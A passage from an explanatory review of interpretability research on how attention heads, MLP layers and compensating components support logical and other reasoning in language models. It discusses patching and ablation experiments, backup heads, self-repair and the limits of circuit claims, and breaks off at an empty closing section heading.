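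In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single head restored more than 30% of the logit difference for choosing a rule. The top 30 of the model's 1,024 heads together restored nearly all of it, and another top 30 did the same for choosing a premise. For stopping, the top heads restored roughly 60–85%. The same proportion of heads gave similar results in the other models. Inserting these heads' corrupted outputs into the clean run also removed most of the preference for the right answer. The researchers ran these tests on new problems and in three formats, two of which express the steps in ordinary sentences.

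The last token before the choice is the same in both prompts, so inserting the clean outputs of all 1,024 heads there would necessarily restore the clean preference. The result is informative because just 30 heads, about 3% of the total, come so close to restoring it. For stopping, the missing 15–40% must involve heads outside the top 30. Even for rules and premises, the 30 heads are only a cross-section in Heimersheim and Nanda's sense, because their clean outputs already contain whatever the model computed at earlier positions and in earlier layers.

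Each choice has its own list of 30 heads, and the lists partly overlap. In Llama, for example, head 24 in layer 17 helps choose both premises and rules.

Reading heads are in earlier layers, and the top 30 generally restored much less of the logit difference. The main exception was the heads that read the premise the model had just selected. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many reading heads carry overlapping information, so that a short list of them is not sufficient and the model can compensate when it loses the heads on that list.

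That is plausible, but the test may explain part of the contrast. The two prompts have different tokens at the altered words, so inserting clean head outputs there leaves the corrupted token's own vector in the residual stream, where later heads can still read it. Even inserting the outputs of the full set of heads might therefore fail to restore the clean answer, a failure that can't happen at the last token before the choice.

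Repeating the ranking in each format gives better evidence that reading is more spread out. In Llama and Qwen3-8B, the lists of heads for choosing premises and rules mostly shared 80–100% of their heads between formats, even when they included the top 27. For most kinds of reading head, the top few were fairly stable, but the overlap fell to about 40–70% in longer lists. All three formats divide a proof into the same steps, so a freer writing style might change the lists more.

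### Removing the heads

Nguyen and colleagues also set the heads' outputs to zero at every token, in the prompt and in the model's own text. For each choice, they removed the top five decision heads and the top five reading heads, or eight of each in Phi-4. This removed about 1% of a model's heads, or about 3% when they removed the heads for all three choices. The table gives the percentage of correct steps on synthetic problems, and its last column gives the percentage of outputs that still had a valid format.

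| Model | Without premise heads | Without stopping heads | Without rule heads | Without all three | Valid format without all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.3 | 32.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100.0 |
| Phi-4 | 36.3 | 60.5 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Removing random heads did much less damage, even when the researchers matched the number of selected heads in each layer. This control, which Tulchinskii and colleagues' test lacked, makes it unlikely that the selected heads matter only because of the layers they are in. But the researchers always removed decision heads and reading heads together, so the table doesn't show which kind caused the collapse.

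Three of the four models kept the format of a proof while getting almost every step wrong. In one example, Phi-4 went from "Rex is a jompus" to "Rex is a numpus", but the rule it cited was only that numpuses are fruity. It later invented a "pmpus". It still added each new category it assigned to Rex to its list of known facts, so the damage did not affect every part of writing a proof.

The results on two existing benchmarks are harder to interpret. With all three groups of heads removed, Phi-4 scored 41.0% on ProofWriter, where guessing gives 33.3%. It scored 35.0% on ProntoQA, which has puzzles about invented categories and where guessing gives 50%. Removing only the rule heads lowered the ProntoQA score further, to 26.2%. A model that had lost only its ability to deduce could still guess, so scores this far below 50% suggest that something else had gone wrong too. Llama scored zero on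 ProntoQA because it kept writing until it reached the length limit and never gave an answer. Qwen3-8B scored 0.4%, but only 15.8% of its outputs still had a valid format.

### Whether the heads serve only logic

Nguyen and colleagues tested the same removals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, removing one group of heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. In Llama and Qwen3-4B, it did more harm than removing random heads, especially when the group was the rule heads. Removing all three groups lowered MMLU scores further, though much less than it lowered scores on the logic benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model can compensate for the loss of one group with the reading heads of the other two, but can't compensate for the loss of all three.

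The losses on MMLU are evidence that these heads do more than logic. Their smaller size is weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems, because a model can often answer an MMLU question from memory, or get it right a quarter of the time by guessing, whereas a proof requires many correct choices in a row. However, MMLU includes a section on formal logic, so some of the loss could come from deduction. Results for each subject would help to separate these explanations.

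Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage on every test may come from the zeros themselves, a problem Li and Janson call spoofing. The layer-matched control only partly addresses this. If the selected heads usually have larger outputs than their neighbours, setting them to zero will disturb later layers more than setting random heads to zero. Repeating the experiment with average outputs in place of zeros would show how much of the collapse remains.

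A study of arithmetic found a similar lack of specialisation. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, had Qwen2.5-0.5B solve word problems both step by step and directly, then inserted head outputs from the step-by-step runs into the direct runs. Single heads had little effect, so they selected sets of heads. Setting one set to zero reduced accuracy on step-by-step problems from 66% to 0%, while doing the same to random heads reduced it to 38%. Removing the selected set also reduced accuracy on bare equations from 34% to 9%, while removing random heads left it unchanged.

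Dura and colleagues don't regard the set of heads they selected as a complete or isolated reasoning circuit. They used only 32 problems, so each one changes accuracy by about three percentage points. Disturbing a control set of heads, chosen by their response to random activations, also lowered step-by-step accuracy to 12.5%. Some of the heads in the main set may therefore just be ones that impair the model in general when disturbed.

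### Several routes to the same word

When a model writes out its steps, the next word is often available in more than one place. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this in Llama-2 7B using ProntoQA puzzles. They divided each solution into ten subtasks of three kinds: deciding what to write about next, copying a statement from the question, and drawing an inference. The heads they selected for inference also worked for the other two kinds, although they had expected each kind to have its own heads.

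Dutta and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the less important heads with averages, because zeros had disrupted the model in early experiments. Depending on the subtask, the model kept 88–100% of its accuracy with between 361 and 549 of its 1,024 heads intact. This is far more than Nguyen and colleagues' 30, but those 30 only had to restore a preference between two candidate tokens while the model's other heads kept running. Here, the intact heads had to produce the right word with only averages from the rest. Dutta and colleagues also didn't search for the smallest possible set, so fewer heads might be enough.

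Dutta and colleagues compared each head's output directly with the vocabulary to see where the answers came from. For each subtask, several heads pointed to the right word, all in the second half of the model. They traced these heads' attention backwards and found that some routes led to the question, others to the steps the model had already written, and a few to the worked examples, where the same word had a different role. The subtasks that required an inference relied more on the written steps.

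If the model can take a word from either the question or its own text, an experiment that changes the word in only one of them may miss the heads that use the other. When Nguyen and colleagues changed a fact, they avoided this problem by also changing it in the model's list of known facts.

The evidence for parallel routes is mostly observational. Dutta and colleagues traced the routes without disabling any of them, since removing one might have caused others to compensate. They therefore found heads that carried the right word, but did not measure how much each route contributed to the output. They also conclude that the routes implement different algorithms, but starting in different places doesn't show this, since the same copying mechanism could work on both the question and the written steps.

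*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes similar findings from other studies. Models often work toward an answer directly from the question while also following the written steps, and the two approaches converge in later layers.

### Models trained to reason

Some newer models have had extra training to write long solutions before they answer. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for heads that joined a model's circuit for mathematics during such training. In a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, setting 5 to 10 of these "reasoning heads" to zero lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%. That difference is one problem out of 30. Removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions lowered the score to zero. In the 7B version, removing the reasoning heads raised the score from 40.0%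 to 53.3%.

This selection leaves out any head that the original model already used for mathematics, so even if the new heads were important, they would be only the part of the circuit that training added. Park and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and off, and found no heads that belonged only to the thinking mode.

Other researchers selected heads by their attention. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and identified "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences of a solution. Removing these heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. The 16 strongest receiver heads usually attended to the same sentences (their average pairwise correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.45 for random heads), so some of them may do overlapping work. *Targeted Retrieval,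 Compact Representations* (2026) tested a narrower skill, finding the next item to write down while counting things in a long text. When many heads were removed, removing those selected for this skill did more harm than removing random heads from the same layers.

In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) asked whether the heads that matter for reasoning differ from those that matter for everything. Mishra measured how much replacing each head's output with its average raised the model's loss on the text of its solutions, then subtracted the head's importance for text without reasoning. The subtraction changed the ranking of heads no more than recomputing the subtracted ranking on the other half of the data did, so these measurements could not reliably identify heads specific to reasoning.

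A preliminary test shows how easily one could mistake a generally important head for a reasoning head. In a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, removing one head reduced accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 60.4% to 2.6%. In the 7B version, removing the corresponding top-ranked head was just as damaging, but removing one of three randomly chosen early heads also lowered accuracy by 45 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from these results, partly because the test didn't distinguish bad reasoning from broken output.

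The same study also zeroed heads from the bottom of the ranking. In the 1.5B distilled model, zeroing about 40 of the 336 heads, starting with those that seemed least important for reasoning, halved accuracy on the maths problems. The outputs almost always kept their format, so the model hadn't simply stopped producing readable answers. Some of the damage may have come from the zeroing method itself, and the study covers mathematics, not formal deduction. But a head can rank near the bottom because other heads make up for its loss, so removing many such heads at once can still take away something the model needs.

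## Components that head searches leave out

Most of the studies described so far searched only attention heads for important components. The toy model with an untouched MLP layer illustrated that an experiment doesn't test a component that runs normally in every condition. A search limited to heads can rank them, but it can't show that heads alone perform the logical inference, however well the selected heads score.

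Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads because only heads move information between tokens. That focus is reasonable for studying how information moves, but drawing a conclusion can also involve combining information already at one position, which an MLP layer can do.

### MLP layers

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues removed MLP layers from GPT-2 small. Removing the first one reversed the sign of the logit difference for indirect object identification. Removing any other single MLP layer had little effect, but removing all eleven others together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. A model that simply could not distinguish the names would score about zero, so something in the remaining model favored the wrong name.

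Split into eleven equal shares, the total drop of 4.66 would be 0.42 each, or 12% of the intact logit difference, which could easily be mistaken for a minor contribution. Alternatively, several MLP layers may do the same job, like the two heads in the OR model. Some of the damage may also be spoofing from the averages themselves. The experiment shows that the 26-head circuit depends on MLP layers, but it doesn't show what those layers compute.

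Small effects can also add up among heads. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label a sentence after seeing labelled examples in the prompt. They measured the model's preference for the right label in nats, a unit of log-probability. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any one of 288 heads changed this preference by at most 0.12 nats. Removing the 24 heads that most opposed the right label raised it by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

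This matters for the evidence on logical inference, which comes mainly from tests on single layers. *A Implies B* patched the MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B one at a time and found that most had an effect below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means that the model fully switches to the other prompt's answer. The paper concluded that MLP layers were relatively unimportant. But the model has 42 MLP layers, and if the 41 after the first had an effect of just 0.05 each and the effects added up, the total would be about 2, twice the full switch. The true joint effect may be much smaller, but the single-layer results don't rule out a large one.

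The exception was again the first MLP layer. The researchers suggest, as others had proposed, that it mostly helps turn each token into a usable vector. That would explain its larger effect, since the two prompts differ in the letter in the question, and patching this layer changes how the model represents that letter. It would also mean that the layer is necessary, even if some would not call what it does reasoning.

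Nguyen and colleagues left MLP layers out of their search for the heads that steer written proofs because, according to earlier work, attention moves and relates information while MLP layers store facts. They also cite *A Implies B* as support, so part of their case depends on the same single-layer tests. The argument is somewhat persuasive for puzzles about invented categories such as jompuses, because the model has no stored facts about them to look up. But MLP layers may do more than store facts, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that these layers may contribute to reasoning.

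Chen, Yan and colleagues provide more direct evidence in a study of propositional logic. Their prompts give facts about A and B and define C in terms of them. At each layer, they replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with averages, in the MLP layer alone, in attention alone or in both. All three versions gave the same order: the facts mattered mainly in early layers, the definition in middle layers and the question in late layers. If MLP layers played no part, replacing their activations alone should not have produced this pattern. However, they emphasize the order of the stages, not the size of the effects, so the result doesn't show how much of the inference takes place in MLP layers.

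MLP layers can also relay what heads write. Gao and Gao studied twenty heads in Qwen3-4B that copy labels to the end of the prompt. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a matched prompt lowered the preference for the right label by 1.08 nats. The drop was 0.81 when they held the inputs of the last six attention layers at their normal values, and 0.39 when they also held the inputs of the last six MLP layers. About 40% of the heads' effect therefore reached the answer through the late MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same procedure did not reduce the effect, so the role of late MLP layers varies between models. It may also vary between experiments, since the late MLP layers counteracted a change in the answer in another test on Qwen3-4B.

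### Work that is the same on both prompts

A patching experiment can miss a component even if the search includes it, because patching detects only responses to the difference between the two prompts. A component with the same output on both prompts scores exactly zero, however much the model's answer depends on it.

Matched prompts make such omissions common. Nguyen and colleagues kept the format and length of each pair the same so that they could attribute any change in the answer to the altered fact or rule. This is a good control, but it cancels out whatever the model does to parse the format. In the jompus task, changing "Every" to "No" won't reveal a component that detects where a premise ends, or one that represents that the answer should be "true" or "false", though the model may need both to solve the puzzle.

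This also affects the single-layer results from *A Implies B*. The prompts there differed only in the question, so patching an MLP layer at the rules and facts could only have zero effect. The small effects therefore aren't evidence that MLP layers are unimportant at those positions.

Chen, Yan and colleagues ran the same problems in two orders. Their corrupted prompts changed a fact, for example from "B is False" to "B is True". When the facts came before the definition of C, patching the residual stream at the end of the definition had a strong effect in the middle layers. When the definition came first, patching there had no effect "by construction", since the original and corrupted prompts were identical up to that point. But replacing the definition's activations with averages showed that the model still needed the definition in that order, which patching could not detect.

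One kind of prompt pair can reveal components that another kind misses. Gao and Gao found that Qwen3-4B chose the right label only about 20% of the time with one example per class, but 60–80% of the time with two. They compared prompts that differed only in whether any label appeared twice, and found a signal in the residual stream that makes later heads attend more to the labels when one has repeated. Sixteen heads in early layers supply about half of this signal. If two prompts differ only in the topic of one sentence, their labels repeat equally, so the signal would largely cancel. A search that used only such pairs could therefore miss the sixteen heads.

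Averages have a milder version of the same problem because they keep whatever is constant across prompts, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name. Wang and colleagues averaged separately over each sentence template to preserve the grammar, so the other heads could still supply grammatical information when they tested their 26 heads alone.

If inference is defined to exclude parsing, much as *A Implies B* does with its narrow "reasoning circuit", a claim that certain components are solely responsible for inference would cover only the components that respond to a particular change in the prompt. A different change could produce a different list.

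### One head, several functions

A whole head may also be too coarse a unit. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, Nguyen and colleagues found that heads 1 and 2 in layer 10 read both the content of rules and the premise the model has just selected. *A Implies B* reports that head (15, 8) in Mistral-7B carries information from the question to the end of the prompt only when the question is about the simpler of the two rules.

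Wang and colleagues separately measured two signals that the same four heads output. In "John gave a drink to", these heads make later heads attend less to "John", the repeated name. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal indicates where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one or both signals were wrong, then inserted the four heads' outputs from those sentences into the normal run. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

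| Token signal | Correct position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for a correct signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. Removing the heads would eliminate both signals at once and give no hint that there were two.

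For logical inference, this means that a selected head may contribute to the deduction and also do unrelated work. A head that mostly does something else may also contribute to the deduction, but too little to meet the selection threshold. A list of whole heads can't represent either case accurately.

### Features and neurons

Some researchers use smaller units than attention heads, which also lets them include MLP layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and they often correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers then drew an attribution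 graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

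This is good evidence that the model goes through an intermediate step. But Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which goes further than removing them, so the size of the effects doesn't measure how much the features normally contribute. They also found a shortcut that contributed to the answer alongside the two-step route. And the model had to recall where Dallas is, a task where one would expect MLP layers to matter. A jompus puzzle supplies its own facts, so the result may not carry over to it.

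The method leaves much of the computation unexplained. Its substitute for the MLP layers doesn't reproduce their output exactly, so each graph includes error nodes, which represent the discrepancy but have no interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, their findings "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model".

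The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can show what a head passes on but not why it attends where it does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own feature graphs, which count a feature's direct effects exactly but ignore its influence on attention patterns. This omission is serious for logic puzzles, because finding the relevant rule depends largely on attending to the right place. The query–key score has the opposite limitation, since it leaves out what a head passes on.

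Arora and colleagues avoided the error nodes by using the MLP layers' own neurons, which need no trained substitute and so introduce no reconstruction error. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps of the same kind of question, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons.

The choice of unit also affected how sparse the computation looked here. In the subject-verb agreement tests, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the individual numbers in the MLP layers' outputs, although both describe the same layers. So a small circuit is not by itself evidence that little of the model is involved.

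Arora and colleagues also treated attention patterns as fixed when they ranked the neurons. The ranking therefore ignores a neuron's effect on where later heads attend, so a neuron that matters only in this way could rank near the bottom. They tested the resulting circuits in the original model, where leaving out such neurons could lower the score. The 200-neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement still did well. These neurons might matter much more in a puzzle where the model has to work out which rule to attend to.

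## Shared work and compensation among heads

Removing a component tests how well the model does without it, which can differ a lot from what the component does in an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 with the heads that choose the right name in GPT-2 small, and later studies found similar behavior in much larger models. These studies tested choosing a name, recalling a fact, labelling a sentence and predicting ordinary text, not logical inference, so their percentages don't apply to logic puzzles. But the rest of the model may also respond when logic heads are removed, so removal tests on those heads have the same problem.

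### The backup heads of GPT-2 small

When GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, contribute much to the choice of name. They attend to "Mary" from the last position and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. The circuit contained several heads of most other kinds, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. When they replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%.

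Wang and colleagues then searched the damaged model for heads that directly affected the output, and found that several minor contributors had become the main ones. They picked out eight of these, using a threshold they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers in the intact model. Two others copy both names equally, and one favors the wrong name.

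Part of the recovery came from two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which are negative name movers that normally attend to a name and lower its logit. After the name movers were removed, these heads lowered the right answer's logit less, and 10.7 even began to raise it.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked more closely at one of the backups, head 10.6. The head is already active in the intact model, where it directly adds 0.07 to the logit difference and gives the right name 29% of its attention. After the name movers are removed, its direct contribution rises to 0.21. Attention to the right name separated the backup heads from control heads almost perfectly, so a researcher could have suspected that they were backups without a removal experiment.

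### Where the 26-head circuit fell short

Wang and colleagues included the backup and negative name movers in their circuit. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the circuit's 26 heads produced a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Their completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compares the two. They removed each of ten random subsets of the circuit, then each class of head in turn, and the circuit and the model gave similar results every time.

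A greedy search, however, found subsets of heads that left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the model's entire logit difference. The search built each subset one head at a time, adding the head that mattered most from a random sample of those remaining. One such subset contained two name movers, two induction heads and a head that marks each token with the previous one. Wang and colleagues could not explain what these mixtures had in common. The search tried only a few of the 67 million possible subsets, so the largest gap could be greater than 3.09.

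The random test was probably too easy. A random subset contains about half of the circuit's heads on average, and removing that many may badly damage both the circuit and the model. The greedy search was better at finding sets of heads whose removal damaged only one of them.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit, without the backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. Judged on faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be better, even though it leaves out ten heads known to affect the answer. The smaller circuit did worse on the random and class tests, but the two did about equally badly on the greedy search.

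### The hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7B Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. Dropout may still encourage backups in GPT-2, but it can't explain all compensation.

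Their analysis compares a component's direct and total effects on the answer's logit. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit after removing the component and letting the rest of the model respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a component can also break later components that need its output.

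The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one layer's entire output at the last position with its outputs on other prompts, then measured the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, removing attention layer 18 in this way made attention layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that answer was removed.

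In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the logit less than they had before.

McGrath and colleagues give two toy cases that a removal test can't distinguish. In both, head A adds 4 to the answer's logit. In the first case, a later layer always subtracts whatever A adds, so the net contribution is 0 with or without A. In the second, a later layer adds nothing while A is present but adds 4 if A is removed, so the net contribution is 4 either way. Removing A doesn't change the logit in either case, although A was producing the model's answer only in the second, where the later layer replaces it.

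### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one head at a time while several models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, read general text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

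Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect on a given token barely predicted the damage from removing the head there.

Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP layer at all. It comes from the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. A head that favors the likely answer usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. With $S'$ for the new divisor, and no other component responding,

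$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If an answer has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for about 30% of self-repair, though they treat the number as a rough indication. Replacing a head's output with zeros tends to shrink the residual stream more than other replacements do. Zeroing one Pythia head sometimes *raised* the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

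Another part of the repair came from individual neurons in the MLP layers. These neurons had been counteracting the head's effect, and did so less once the head was removed. In Llama 7B, a single neuron often restored a tenth or more of a head's direct effect. But the neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so the head's backups can't be given as one fixed list.

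Rushing and Nanda also suggest a more speculative explanation. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it signals that the job is done. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job instead. Backup name movers fit this account because they move names on other text. Induction heads and the heads that mark previous tokens fit it poorly because they didn't seem to self-repair, although the evidence for this is anecdotal.

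### Counterweights in the intact model

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that the mechanism already operates before anyone removes anything. In their study of true/false verdicts in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they set one or two important neurons to various doses from +1 (the normal value) to −1 (the value on the partner statement). A component that switches on only after a loss should stay flat and then jump. They found that later components mostly followed a straight line,

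$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $E_r$ is the contribution of component $r$ to the verdict and $\lambda$ is the dose. When $\gamma_r$ is negative, $r$ contributes more as the important neurons' signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same law, all as counterweights. A head can help the answer in the intact model and help more once the name movers are gone, as head 10.6 did when its contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21.

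The 52-to-16 majority of counterweights may not be typical, since Ahmad and colleagues selected components that write words for truth or falsity. The linear relationship also holds only within the range of doses that occur naturally. Within that range, though, it weakens the defence that a compensating component is just a spare that plays no part in the ordinary answer. A counterweight responds to the selected component's signal on every run, so it already helps produce the answer.

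*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect between whole layers. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. Doubling the earlier layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the output was removed, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which looks like compensation. GPT-2 lacks this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the original backup heads.

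### Compensation and model size

A removal test would be easier to interpret if large models compensated less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that they do, at least on the name-choosing task. They zeroed heads that write the right name and split the result into

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removed, and $H$ is the actual fall in the logit difference. $R$ is the gain from weaker suppression by suppression heads, the same kind of head as the negative name movers. $B$ is the net response of all the remaining heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of rescaling. With ten heads zeroed, GPT-2 XL recovered 0.97, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from the other components and the rest from rescaling.

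They then compared six Pythia models, each with enough heads removed to take away 0.5 of direct contribution. These are the results for the smallest and the largest:

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Amount restored | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Change in logit difference | about +0.05 | about −0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

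The same loss was clear in the large model but did not show in the small one. One reason is that the small model's suppression heads had been suppressing much more, so easing that suppression could compensate for more of the loss. Other attention heads also responded less in the larger models.

McGrath and colleagues found 70% compensation in a 7B model, so model size is clearly not the only factor. They removed whole layers and tested factual recall. Nobody has measured compensation on a deduction task in a model like Llama 3 8B, and the Pythia trend is weak evidence that it would be small.

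### Ninety heads sharing one job

A head can also have a small removal effect without compensation, because many heads each do a little of the work. Gao and Gao found this in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads. Their prompts contain labeled sentences and one for the model to label, often with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". About ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels of sentences that match the unlabeled one. Removing the most important reader lowers the model's preference for the right label by only 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers together lowers it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changes almost nothing.

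No head in the model directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer. A preference of 1.3 nats therefore needs at least seven heads, and the real number is much higher. When Gao and Gao changed the prompt so that the other label became correct, it took 14 heads to account for half of the change in direct contributions and 46 to account for 80%.

The readers aren't interchangeable, either. Gao and Gao removed 17 of the twenty readers and quadrupled the output of the other three. If the heads differed only in how much they wrote, quadrupling should have recovered most of the loss. It reduced the loss from 0.89 to 0.46 nats with rare words as labels and barely helped with symbol labels, so the removed heads must have carried information that the other three lacked.

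The choice of metric can make shared work look like full redundancy. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about images that conflict with what they already know. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those examples, removing any single head left the answer unchanged. Single removals still shifted the model's underlying preference, but not enough to change the answer, so accuracy would not show these contributions. In PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for about 60% of the group's effect, so the degree of sharing depends on the model.

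### Heads that work against the answer

In Qwen3-4B, 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the preference for the right label on average. Removing all of them raises the preference by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, compared with 0.22 for random heads. However, the model then tends to give whichever label came last. The readers favor labels near the end of the prompt, and the brakes counteract this by writing against the most recent label. This opposes the right answer on many prompts but makes the model less dependent on the order of the examples.

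Opposing heads can also compensate for each other. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, which normally has a logit difference of about 3.10, removing one of the two negative name movers gives 3.13 or 3.27. Removing both gives 4.07, well above the full model's 3.56. (One entry in the same table implies a normal value of 2.62 instead, but on that figure too the joint effect is larger than the two separate effects combined.)

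This makes it hard to interpret a circuit that outperforms its model. Gao and Gao let only a selected set of heads run normally at the last position of the prompt and replaced the other heads' outputs there with their outputs from a comparable prompt. All heads ran normally at earlier positions, as did the late MLP layers at the last position. The table shows the preference for the right label in nats.

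| Heads kept at the last position | Symbol labels | Rare words as labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Selected 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Selected 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the preference. In this version of the test, they keep 49% and 59%. They keep somewhat more when averages replace the other heads' outputs. The 189 heads produce a preference more than twice that of the intact model.

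Gao and Gao call this larger circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, which is reasonable if "complete" means having enough heads to produce the behavior. But a score above 100% is evidence that these heads are not solely responsible, because replacing the outputs of the other 963 heads could not have raised the score if those heads had no influence on the answer. Gao and Gao themselves find that the late heads outside the circuit lower the score on balance.

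Even the helpful heads were hard to list in full. With the 189 heads kept, replacing the others in layers 0 to 19 still caused a loss of 0.07 to 0.17 nats. Gao and Gao had already tested all 640 heads in those layers one by one, and all but four had effects within 0.02 nats of zero. They describe the loss as the sum of hundreds of effects of a few thousandths of a nat each, far too small to identify individually.

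The test was also very sensitive to the choice of replacement outputs. When these were averages over natural text, an earlier set of 67 heads did no better than a random set or no heads at all. In an early version, Gao and Gao mistakenly took replacements from a prompt with the same sentences but a different pair of labels, which gave the circuit extra help. With this error, the 79-head circuit scored 0.49 nats above the intact model on symbol labels, and after the correction it scored 0.28 nats below.

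### How to read a removal test

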